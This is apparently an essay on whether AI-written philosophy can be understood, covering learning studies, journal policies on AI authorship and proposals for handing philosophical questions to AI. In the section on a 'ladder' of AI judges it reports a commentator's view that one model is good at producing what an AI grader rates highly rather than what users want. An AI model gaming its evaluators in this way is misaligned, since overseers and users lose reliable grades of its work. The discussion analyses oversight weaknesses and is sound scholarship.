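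*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether players had only memorised the program's moves. It used another program, KataGo, to evaluate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. It rose even among the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60% of the total. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 almost every game had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, a situation that a memorised sequence would not have covered.

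So the players had learned something they could use in new situations. They might still have picked up good habits without knowing why the habits worked, and a record of moves can't show whether they knew.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the opening patterns that Go players have refined over many centuries. It covers nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defines a pattern as the first eight moves in a corner. The pattern that became most popular after AI Go programs appeared had almost never been played before, and it soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played. The combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been between 8% and 13% for years, rose to as much as 37%.

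The best players changed most. By 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so a player needs a lot of skill to work out what a new pattern is for and how to continue from it. That fits the grandmasters' experience, but the figures show only that top players adopted the patterns more, which may be because they spent more time using the programs.

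The loss of variety could matter more in philosophy than in Go, where players who all copy a bad opening will start losing to somebody who doesn't.

### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

Many people consult a chatbot to finish a task, so a grandmaster who spends hours on an AI's moves is hardly a typical user. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) examines how using a chatbot to finish work affects students who will later have to manage without it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, who had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

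The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. Some students worked with their usual materials. Others could also use a version of GPT-4 much like the ordinary ChatGPT, which would give them the answer if they asked. A third group used a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld the answers. All the students then took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that, compared with students who practised without AI, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did no better or worse on the test. If the students without AI had got 30 problems in 100 right in both practice and the test, students with the ordinary chatbot would have got about 44 right in practice and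 about 25 on the test, and students with the tutor would have got about 68 right in practice and 30 on the test.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. This is plausible, but some of the harm may have come from bad explanations. The 2023 chatbot got many of the problems wrong, whereas the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. A present-day chatbot would make fewer mistakes, which would remove that part of the harm but might make copying even more tempting.

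The tutor's result is more surprising because its students solved more than twice as many problems with its help, yet kept none of that gain when they worked alone. A hint that gets students past the hard step may let them skip the part of the exercise they would have learned from.

A mathematics test doesn't measure understanding perfectly, since a student can pass by remembering a procedure. But students who can't solve a slightly different problem on their own have probably not understood much. Those who had used AI lost some of the benefit of practising without noticing. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even the high achievers among them were too optimistic about what they had learned.

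### Summaries and web searches

People usually consult a chatbot about philosophy to read a summary of a topic such as free will, not to practise for a test. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared this way of learning with ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a practical topic, such as growing vegetables, either from a chatbot's summary or from web pages they found through links. In several experiments, they then wrote advice for someone else.

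People who had read AI summaries reported shallower knowledge than people who had searched the web, even when the main facts were the same. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from found the summary readers' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who search the web have to choose pages, compare them and put the information together themselves, while readers of a summary don't.

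The blind ratings are better evidence than the participants' own reports, because people judge their own knowledge badly, but nobody tested whether the participants could answer a new question about vegetables. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that they were paid regardless of the quality of their advice and had little personal interest in the topics. Someone who wanted to grow tomatoes might have asked the chatbot more questions.

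The same explanation could apply to a summary of philosophical arguments. A reader who works through two papers on free will has to notice that the authors mean different things by "free". If a chatbot points this out in its first sentence, the reader learns about the ambiguity without getting any practice in spotting one.

Later work supports the warning about copying, but doesn't show that learning with AI is generally harmful. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant for explanations did better than people who let it write the code. But those who asked may have been more curious to begin with, so this doesn't prove that asking for explanations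 is why they did better.

Reviews of many studies are more favourable to AI. *The calculator analogy* (2026) describes four large reviews from 2025, all of which associate the use of language models with higher achievement, but warns that the research is young and its methods vary widely. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) combined 12 randomised trials of chatbot learning aids, with 955 students. On average, students with a chatbot scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge, which would put a typical chatbot user ahead of about 70% of the students without one. But results varied so much between trials that the effect in a new trial could plausibly be anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88 standard deviations, and the reviewers had very low certainty in the result. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning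 outcomes in higher education* (2026) found no reliable difference between newer and older models, so a better chatbot alone does not seem to improve learning.

These findings are compatible with Bastani's. A student without a teacher to ask may learn a lot from a chatbot that answers questions, while another may learn less because the chatbot has done the exercise for them. The reviews also mostly measure factual knowledge and course achievement. A student can do well on a multiple-choice test about lithium without being able to work out what a doctor should do when a patient taking it gets dehydrated.

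### Feeling that one understands

The Turkish students were wrong about how much they had learned. When people overestimate how well they could explain something, as many do with how a helicopter works, psychologists call it an illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI can create this illusion and two others in scientists, who may end up producing more while understanding less.

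They think that people who rely on an AI for an explanation easily mistake its knowledge for their own. The mistake is natural because most knowledge is shared. A homeowner who says "we know how to wire a house safely" may not know how, and usually doesn't need to, because an electrician does.

In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to people and told some of them that scientists had explained the phenomena, without saying what the explanation was. These people rated their understanding higher than people who were told that scientists had not yet explained the phenomena did. When the researchers added that the explanation was secret, the effect disappeared.

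Their result suggests two dangers with AI-written philosophy. Readers may feel they understand an available argument they have never studied, because they could look it up. An openly opaque result should produce less of this feeling, because nobody has an explanation to borrow, but a fluent simplified version might bring it back. So people could overestimate their understanding of an AI's clear summary more than their understanding of a proof of 17 million lines, which hardly anyone would claim to understand.

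Searching the web can create the illusion too. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online became more confident that they could explain unrelated things. Web users may do more work than people who read a chatbot's summary, as Melumad and Yun say, but they don't always distinguish what they know from what they can look up.

Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. The same could happen in philosophy if a chatbot lists five theories of free will with a fair objection to each, and the reader concludes that one of the five must be right. The list may well have left out an unpopular theory, or the possibility that the question is confused.

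The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI has no standpoint, or represents all standpoints, when it reflects its training data and the choices of the people who built it. This illusion would be particularly misleading in ethics. The couple planning a wedding might discount an aunt's opinion because they know which side of the family she is on, but take a chatbot's opinion as neutral.

Messeri and Crockett's article is an argument about scientists that draws on earlier psychology, so it doesn't show how often AI users have these illusions. The overconfidence of the students in Turkey is some evidence for the first illusion. A simple remedy is to ask people to explain something before they rate their understanding of it, because their ratings usually fall after they try. A reader can do this with a philosophical argument by closing the chat window and writing the argument out from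 memory.

### Rating machine-written philosophy and ethics

Several studies have asked readers to judge machine writing on philosophical subjects. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, an older model, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers per question from the model without choosing the best. Readers then had to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

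Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers had expected experts on Dennett's work to score about 80%, but the 25 who took part averaged 51%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary research participants did hardly better than chance. This was a striking result for what is now a very old model. But the readers were judging whether an answer sounded like Dennett, which they could do by recognising his favourite phrases. Nobody tested whether they had learned anything about the mind or free will.

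*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) includes a study in which 900 participants rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. Some of the advice came from GPT-4o and some from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' questions in The New York Times' column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated the AI's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

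When the study first appeared, Scientific American quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought people should be skeptical of such findings because the dilemmas in the column are so difficult. If nobody knows the right answer to a dilemma, a high rating for correctness mainly means that the raters agreed with the advice or found it convincing.

It is also possible that they liked the way it was written. In an earlier experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, described by the British Psychological Society, 286 people read ten pairs of human and AI moral evaluations and tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so the AI had a lower standard to beat than Appiah's. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies that the AI's style was responsible for its higher ratings.

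The readers' approval would not measure their understanding even if style had no effect on it. Somebody can find advice thoughtful and agree with all of it, yet be unable to say what it implies for a slightly different dilemma. A student may also understand an argument for eating less meat but give it a low rating because they resent it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025) describes a similar case, a study of undergraduates who reported being more mentally engaged when they used ChatGPT but did worse on a test than students who had studied in the traditional way.

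High ratings may still matter for deference, because people are more likely to follow advice they trust, but no one can tell from the ratings whether the advice is good.

### Testing what readers of philosophy understood

None of these studies of machine-written ethics and philosophy tested whether readers understood what they had read. A 2018 study of human teaching by Simon Cullen and colleagues came closer. Students in a university seminar spent a term diagramming the arguments in philosophy papers, and they improved more than a comparison group on reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Those questions measure a general skill, though, so a student could answer them well without remembering any of the papers.

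A more direct experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give one group an AI's argument that eating meat is wrong, a second group a human philosopher's argument for the same conclusion, and a third group only the conclusion, from a source they trusted. A week later, without access to the text, everyone would answer questions based on Hills's six abilities, such as whether the argument would still work if the animals lived well and died painlessly.

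Markers could score the answers without deciding whether eating meat is wrong, because the questions are about what follows from the argument. Philosophy teachers do the same when they give a good mark to an essay they disagree with. The third group's scores would show how much people can work out from the conclusion alone, and comparing the other two groups' scores would show whether machine-written arguments are harder or easier to learn from. Researchers could also let some readers question the AI about its argument, as Go players tried out moves on Leela Zero.

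This would work only for arguments that the markers understood. If no human could follow an argument, the AI would have to write the marking scheme, and a high score would show only that readers could predict the AI's answers.

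## How philosophers have received AI-written work

The AI-written philosophy that people argued about in 2025 and 2026 was ordinary academic prose that philosophers could read and criticise in the usual way. Many of them still didn't want it. The disputes are therefore a useful comparison, because these philosophers' objections can't depend on readers being unable to understand the work.

### An article written mostly by Claude

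Simon Goldstein's July 2026 article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* caused the biggest argument. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article — On Purpose*, Goldstein compared his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

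The editors knew this when they published the paper. They listed Goldstein as the only author, and Claude appears in the acknowledgements. According to Svensson, editor-in-chief Jason Brennan explained that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow journals to name an AI as an author. Goldstein included a report on how he and Claude had worked.

Goldstein wanted to discover new, important truths, and by that standard it hardly matters who writes the sentences. Brennan called the publication an experiment. In *Philosophically speaking*, Linacre (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "a reasonable question" whether journals should require more prominent disclosure, and that readers' comments might inform the journal's eventual policy.

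Goldstein's post about the article had more than 340 comments by late September, and Svensson describes the commenters as either furious or delighted. Some agreed that philosophy is a search for truth and that philosophers should use whatever helps. Others, in her joking summary, wanted to quit their jobs, move to the forest and write slowly with pen and paper. Many complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson answers that this problem is not new in philosophy, and that few philosophers could honestly claim to have had a completely new idea either.

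In her account, these complaints about style come closest to a complaint about understanding. But nobody would ban human philosophers for clumsy prose, which a good editor can repair.

### What the ban protects

By 24 August the journal had decided to prohibit AI-authored content, and Seth Lazar, an associate editor, posted the new policy online. According to the policy, as quoted in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, journals exist partly to spread new knowledge and partly for the "identification and credentialing of talented researchers". The policy contrasts the "many other means available to share new knowledge" with the few ways to credential researchers.

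This reason is surprisingly narrow. It leaves open that an AI-written article might contain new knowledge and that readers might benefit from it elsewhere. The problem is that the article can't show a hiring committee that the person named on it is good at philosophy. If Goldstein had written every word himself, the same text would have been better evidence of his ability. This is a real loss for committees and job candidates, but not for someone who wants to learn from the argument.

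In *Publishing Robots* (2025), Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy, and that editors should strongly consider an AI's paper if it is original, well written and insightful. They imagine that Bob wakes up to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They expect most people to agree that a journal should publish it, and they would say the same if he had produced it by throwing his laptop down the stairs.

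Bob could then make a career of sleepwriting, despite being a terrible philosopher when awake, and beat a better candidate to a job. Eva and colleagues reply that this is the hiring committee's problem. Editors don't reject a brilliant undergraduate's paper because of what it might do for the student's career. In a utopia where nobody needed a job, people would still want something like journals.

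A few thousand sleepwriters would make publication records useless. Eva and colleagues think committees would adapt by giving more weight to teaching and service. That seems plausible in the long run, though they admit it might come too late for someone up for tenure next year.

The ban's defenders also understate how hard it is to share knowledge outside journals. Anyone can put a paper on a website, but few people will read it unless somebody they trust has checked it first. If journals refuse all AI-written work, some other institution will have to check it.

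Eva and colleagues suggest that a human sponsor should check each AI paper's citations, vouch for its quality and submit it. Journals could limit each philosopher to one such paper a year, so that editors don't get more submissions than they can handle. Sponsors and editors would answer for any mistakes. Journals already publish work by people who can't answer for their mistakes, such as authors who die after an editor has accepted their paper.

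But even these enthusiasts want philosophy that people can follow. They worry that if AIs reviewed one another's papers, philosophy might develop its own vocabulary and interests and leave humans behind. They want journals to publish excellent work "because it helps humans philosophize". Their argument for ignoring who wrote a paper therefore assumes that somebody will understand it.

### Responsibility for an argument nobody can grasp

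In December 2025, the journal *Ethics* announced that it will not consider papers with an AI author or co-author, because an AI can't take responsibility for what it asserts (Daily Nous, *Ethics Announces AI Policy*). Authors may include AI-generated material if they disclose it, but presenting a chatbot's objections as their own is plagiarism. Authors may have to find out whether the chatbot took an objection from a human philosopher. The editors value human creativity, so other things being equal, they may think less of a paper whose ideas came from elsewhere.

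Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, explained that authors can still use a chatbot to fix a clumsy sentence, since the idea remains theirs. Fritz Allhoff thought the rules were too strict about AI. He pointed out that philosophers also take ideas from conversations with spouses and students, and often forget where they got them.

Martin Peterson raised a harder case in the same discussion. Nobody objects when medical researchers use AI to develop a vaccine, provided they say so. Suppose a philosopher can solve an urgent moral problem only with an AI's help, because the argument is too complex for any human to grasp in full. The AI checks that the argument is valid, and the philosopher names the AI as a co-author. Portmore confirmed that *Ethics* would not publish the paper.

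His answer concerned the AI's name on the paper, which the philosopher could remove. But the philosopher would still have to take responsibility for an argument that nobody could fully understand. That might be reasonable if a proof assistant had checked the reasoning. The philosopher could defend the premises, explain how the formal statement matched the moral problem, and rely on the program for the thousands of intermediate steps. If the AI had only said that the argument was valid, the philosopher would be vouching for something they could not judge. So a rule about responsibility requires somebody to understand the argument, but how much depends on what else has checked it.

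Editors at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* went further in October, publishing a policy that describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", which aims to cultivate understanding "rather than merely the generation of truths" (BJPS 2026). Authors who use AI to produce arguments, proofs, examples or summaries of other people's work risk immediate rejection, and the risk increases the more they use it. They may be able to use it for technical jobs, such as writing the code for a formal model. The editors call the policy a precaution and expect to revise it.

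Hannon, Nguyen and Keren would probably like that description of philosophy's aim. But it doesn't justify the rule, because a clear paper by an AI could cultivate its readers' understanding just as well as one by a person. The rule depends mainly on the words "by persons", which need their own defence, perhaps the one Kaufman gives when he compares philosophy to literature. Another possible defence is that authors understand their subject better when they have to produce the arguments themselves.

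Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that the editors of several leading journals will meet in New York in April 2027 to discuss a common approach to AI use in research. Kenny Easwaran doubted that the whole profession could or should agree on one, and preferred that different groups try different rules.

### Authorship as evidence

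In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel gave a reason for rejecting AI-written submissions that concerns readers rather than careers or credit. Daily Nous reproduced much of his argument. Readers have little time and can't judge every detail of a paper outside their specialism, so they rely on evidence of how good the argument is likely to be, such as the journal it appeared in. Schwitzgebel thinks expert authorship is also evidence of this kind, because experts think better than language models and choose words with a sensitivity they may not notice themselves. An expert's approval of a model's draft is weaker evidence, because it is easy to accept a word that is only roughly right.

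Schwitzgebel says this would hold even if the two texts were identical. He is right. A patient likewise has more reason to take a pill from a pharmacist than an identical pill from a stranger, although both would have the same effect. Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, so his point is about which texts deserve attention and trust, not what they are worth to someone who already understands them.

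Dale Miller replied that publication in *Ethics* is such good evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Another commenter disagreed, because papers in top journals vary a lot and the author has usually thought about the topic more than any referee. Miller granted this for authors he respects, but he was not sure why he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI in the same journal.

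Miller's reply helps readers more than editors, who have to decide before a paper is published. Editors' experience so far supports Schwitzgebel. In the comments under Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Easwaran said that as an editor he had suspected AI authorship in about a dozen submissions, and that only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Some of the submissions set up a formal system and never used it, and about half seemed to argue that an AI can't be a knower. Daniel Greco, who had seen other suspected AI-written papers as an editor and referee, said that they went on for pages without saying much. These are only impressions, and they probably make AI look worse than it is, because an editor who reads a good AI-written paper may not suspect that AI wrote it.

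Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about experts' words but worried about making it a rule. Nobody can publicly verify that a person wrote a paper, so editors would have to rely on authors' honesty or their own impressions. Well-known philosophers would get the benefit of the doubt, and anonymous review would suffer.

Schwitzgebel's argument depends on experts being better at philosophy than language models. Chess players once had the same reason to prefer a grandmaster's advice to a computer's, but a strange move now deserves more attention if an engine recommends it. If AI improved enough at philosophy, human authorship might likewise become a reason to give a work lower priority.

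### Whether to persist with a difficult passage

Schwitzgebel's argument matters most when a text is hard to follow. Meme, the commenter who gave half-written papers to Claude, had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human would be worth the effort. Jessie Ewesmont likewise used to look for a way to make sense of a hard text because she knew that the author "must've meant something by it". Now she might find that the text is chatbot nonsense and that she has wasted her time.

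A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader thinks that a hard passage has a 95% chance of making sense if an expert wrote it, and a 60% chance if an AI did. If it makes sense, an hour's work has a 50% chance of revealing how. If it doesn't, no amount of work will help. After an hour without success, the chance that the expert's passage makes sense is

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.90.

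For the AI's passage it is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43.

After a second failed hour, the figures are about 83% and 27%. A sensible reader might therefore try the expert's passage a third time and give up on the AI's, even if the two were equally good.

It is hard to get understanding from testimony, but people often need to trust an author before they will do the work needed to understand an argument. An AI could write an intelligible argument that takes ten hours to follow, and people might never spend that long on it. Anyone who hadn't worked through it would find it difficult to distinguish from an argument that no human could understand.

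A good reason to favor sponsors is that someone who had already understood the passage could solve the problem by vouching for it. Similarly, a mathematician who gets stuck in a long proof still knows that it works if a proof assistant such as Lean has checked it. Philosophers have no such guarantee for an argument in prose, and if no human could follow it, they would have no sponsor either. They could rely only on the AI's record with arguments that people had checked.

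Readers' old habit of trusting human authors sometimes misled them. Meme made an exception for obscurantists, and people have surely spent years studying human philosophers who meant less than they seemed to.

### How much AI text journals already contain

A human byline is weaker evidence than it used to be that a paper was written without AI. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today’s Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates, from a sample of 11,957 papers, that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance.

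Noichl used MELD, an open-source program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated. He set the cutoff for counting a text as AI-generated using papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which appeared before ChatGPT existed, so that the program wrongly flagged 1% of them. In its developers' own tests, MELD caught 99.7% of AI texts at that error rate.

If MELD flagged 12 of every 100 recent papers, about one would probably be a false alarm, and the true share of AI-assisted papers would be nearer 11%. But Noichl suspects that MELD is worse at recognising text from the newest models. If it caught only 80% of AI-assisted papers, the same count would imply a true share of about 14%. Pangram, which sells a detector, reports only one false alarm in 10,000, but at around five dollars a paper, using it would have cost Noichl about $60,000.

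Noichl's broad use of "assistance" is a bigger problem than these errors. He counted any text that an AI appeared to have generated or processed, so a paper that ChatGPT had translated from German might count the same as one that Claude had mostly written. His figure therefore doesn't measure the share of philosophy written by AI, but it does suggest that many philosophers have already read AI-assisted work without knowing it. Svensson remarks that readers of Goldstein's article at least knew what they were reading.

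### Judging the work without the name

Yibo Meng and three colleagues tried to separate philosophers' opinions of AI from their opinions of its work. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study in which they interviewed 16 philosophy scholars about AI and asked them to assess philosophical answers without knowing which ones an AI had written.

Participants in the interviews first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally argued that it lacks the understanding, body and responsibility that real philosophy requires. They did not become more pessimistic about its performance. When they judged the anonymous answers, they credited the AI with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

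Meng and colleagues think the participants failed to adjust their beliefs as the systems improved. Weinberg suspects there may be some truth in a less polite explanation, that the participants were moving the goalposts. But the two sets of opinions don't have to conflict, because the interviews were about whether an AI can really think philosophically and the ratings were about what it had written. Someone could consistently call an answer original while denying that its producer understood it. With only 16 participants, the study also can't show how common either opinion is among philosophers.

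*The Counterexample Game* (2026) tested models by having them find a counterexample to a definition, repair the definition, and repeat the process. It found significant agreement between people and models on the task, but more rounds produced longer definitions that were not necessarily better. This is a familiar danger in philosophy. A definition of knowledge with a dozen extra clauses might survive every known counterexample without helping readers understand knowledge any better.

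*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested how well models judge philosophical arguments. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest mistakes after barely thinking about the argument. The models tested, including GPT-5, are now well behind the best available.

A contest may give a more current picture. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore invited people to submit essays on any philosophical topic, written mostly by AI, with a report on how they had produced them. The announcement of the *AI Philosophy Competition* lists David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Greco among the judges, and prizes totalling $11,000. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. They aim to "gauge the philosophical capabilities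 of AI" in a way that philosophers can see for themselves, according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*.

The winning essays should show how good AI philosophy can be when people try hard to get it, but not what a typical chatbot user would receive. The judges will know that every essay is mostly AI-written, which might make them harsher or more generous than usual. By contrast, Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that entrants for a 2027 prize in philosophy of mind may use AI but must remove anything that would reveal whether they did. Its judges will assess each essay without the evidence that Schwitzgebel thinks readers need. Neither competition will measure what readers learn from the essays.

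### Readers who stop writing

Greco hopes good AI papers will find readers. He values a philosophy paper as he values a mathematical proof, for the understanding it gives people, and thinks this value doesn't depend on who wrote it. A commenter called Nick replied that better papers would have to outweigh a lot of harm, including the power automation gives to the machines' owners and the loss of creative careers for young people.

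Greco shared some of these worries, but compared philosophers who would keep AI out of philosophy to a doctor who finds cancer research meaningful and therefore hopes that nobody else finds a cure, which would be perverse. He thinks that if philosophy benefits people other than philosophers, the profession can't refuse those benefits just to keep its work meaningful.

Daniel Groll replied that philosophy papers differ from cures. People can benefit from a cure without appreciating it, and perhaps without knowing about it, if an AI secretly adds it to the water supply. But he saw "no point to having better philosophy papers if we cannot appreciate them". This is right about papers as things to read, but less clearly right about their conclusions, since a paper on fish pain that nobody appreciated could still lead to a rule that spared fish from pain.

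Groll also worried that people who left more philosophy to AI might lose the ability to appreciate what the AI produced, because people learn to appreciate philosophy largely by doing it. Someone objected that people who can't paint still enjoy paintings. But enjoying a painting is easier than finding the weak premise in an argument. Greco himself thought that readers must construct arguments to understand philosophy, just as they must work through proofs to understand mathematics. He gave the example of his college logic course, which he had loved even though he never expected to prove a new theorem.

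The experiments on learning give both of them some support. The Turkish students who let a chatbot solve their practice problems did worse on their own, while the Go professionals who studied with programs kept playing and got better. Philosophers who read AI papers and still write objections to them would probably be more like the professionals. But if universities stopped training people to write philosophy because good papers already existed, there might eventually be few readers who could tell a good paper from one that is merely fluent, or understand papers that anyone in the field could follow in 2026.

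## Proposals for handing philosophical questions to AI

Some people want to hand philosophical questions to AI even though few readers, or none, may be able to judge the answers. They are mainly concerned with decisions that depend on philosophy, such as how to treat animals or machines that might be able to suffer. Humans could easily get these decisions wrong, and a more capable mind might get them right. But people who can't judge an answer still have to decide whether to rely on it, and each proposal gives them a different basis for deciding.

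### Leaving the old questions for later

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that philosophers could leave some of their oldest questions to more capable successors. He argues that the value of a discovery lies in having the information earlier than we otherwise would. A mathematician who proves a theorem ten years before anyone else gives the world ten years' use of it. If much better thinkers are on the way, whether machines or people with enhanced minds, a human who answers an old question now makes the answer available only a little sooner. Bostrom calls his strategy one of "deferred gratification". Philosophers would meanwhile work to make it more likely that their successors are competent.

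People alive today wouldn't have to understand the answers, but somebody would need to understand the successors well enough to tell whether they were competent. Bostrom says designers should aim for a machine reliable enough to recognise its own failings, because it could then correct them. He doesn't think this requires a perfect theory of reasoning. Such a machine would correct many mistakes. If it gave too much weight to simple theories, it might notice that they kept failing, but if it gave no weight to animals' pain, it might never come across anything it regarded as a failure.

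Waiting matters more for some questions than for others. If an AI settles in 2045 whether fish feel pain, the answer will come too late for the fish people catch before then. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, which implies that an early answer is valuable when somebody can use it in the meantime. The argument is weaker for people who want to understand free will for themselves. A philosopher of seventy may not live until the successors exist, and anyone who does will still have to work through the reasons.

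Bostrom also thinks people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than theirs. He applies this to the choice of the machine's goals. Without knowing the right moral theory, its designers could tell it to work out and do whatever is morally right, or whatever people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The designers would still have to understand their own instruction, and "what people would want" leaves open which people count and how much their views may change. Two machines could interpret it differently and reach opposite conclusions about eating meat, and the designers might have no way to tell which had followed the instruction.

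### A ladder of judges

In a July 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog describes a way to produce a competent successor in stages. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they do philosophy, and developers modify the AIs to get better grades. This should produce AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than most human philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. The graders assess the quality of the reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own views.

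The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit does very good work than to match it. If this holds at every level, each generation can pick out a successor better than itself.

Human philosophers have to understand only the work of the first generation. By the fifth, they are relying on four earlier rounds of judging by AIs, and they may be unable to follow either the philosophy or the reasons for the grades. Even quite reliable judges can go wrong over that many rounds. If each of ten judges is right with a probability of 0.95, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten are right is

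0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

To raise this to 90%, each judge would have to be right about 99% of the time.

One mistake need not ruin the whole ladder, because a later generation might recover. If a generation that had gone wrong had a 30% chance of choosing a sound successor, the tenth generation would be sound about 86% of the time. If each round instead followed the majority of three judges, all ten rounds would go right about 93% of the time, even with no chance of recovery.

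Both remedies depend on judges not sharing the same mistakes. Suppose the first human graders slightly prefer essays that sound confident. Developers would then produce AIs that write confidently and probably favor confidence when they grade the next generation. Every judge would approve, and adding judges would only make the result look more certain. There is already some reason to worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but an AI with that skill would do well on the ladder whether or not it was good at philosophy.

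Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers on which they agree. This would expose mistakes found in only one ladder, but it would be less useful against mistakes that all the AIs had picked up from the same books and websites. It would give people no answer where the ladders disagreed, which might be on most of the questions they cared about. Bentham's Bulldog also raises the possibility that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian would be equally good philosophers. In that case, the ladders could keep producing better philosophers who never agreed.

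### Whether people recognise better work than their own

Judging is probably often easier than doing. A diner can tell that a soup is excellent without being able to cook it, and a student can spot a false premise in an argument they could not have thought of. But people often recognise superior skill by its results. A club chess player knows that a grandmaster is better because the grandmaster keeps winning, but might not be able to tell which of two grandmasters' moves was stronger. Most people who read Parfit now also know his reputation already.

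Philosophers would also have to agree on what they were grading. A scholar of Jacques Derrida and a logician might disagree about whether an essay was good philosophy, or philosophy at all. Telling them to grade only skill, not conclusions, wouldn't help, because they disagree about what the skill is. A panel of Derrida scholars would therefore start a very different ladder from a panel of logicians.

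*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of AI safety research, gives some idea of how well experts and AIs recognise good work when there is no result to judge it by. The study had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. Four researchers read each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Some had strong views about which techniques would work, and some had misread a proposal.

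The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that researchers scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Most others did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at carrying out tasks on their own.

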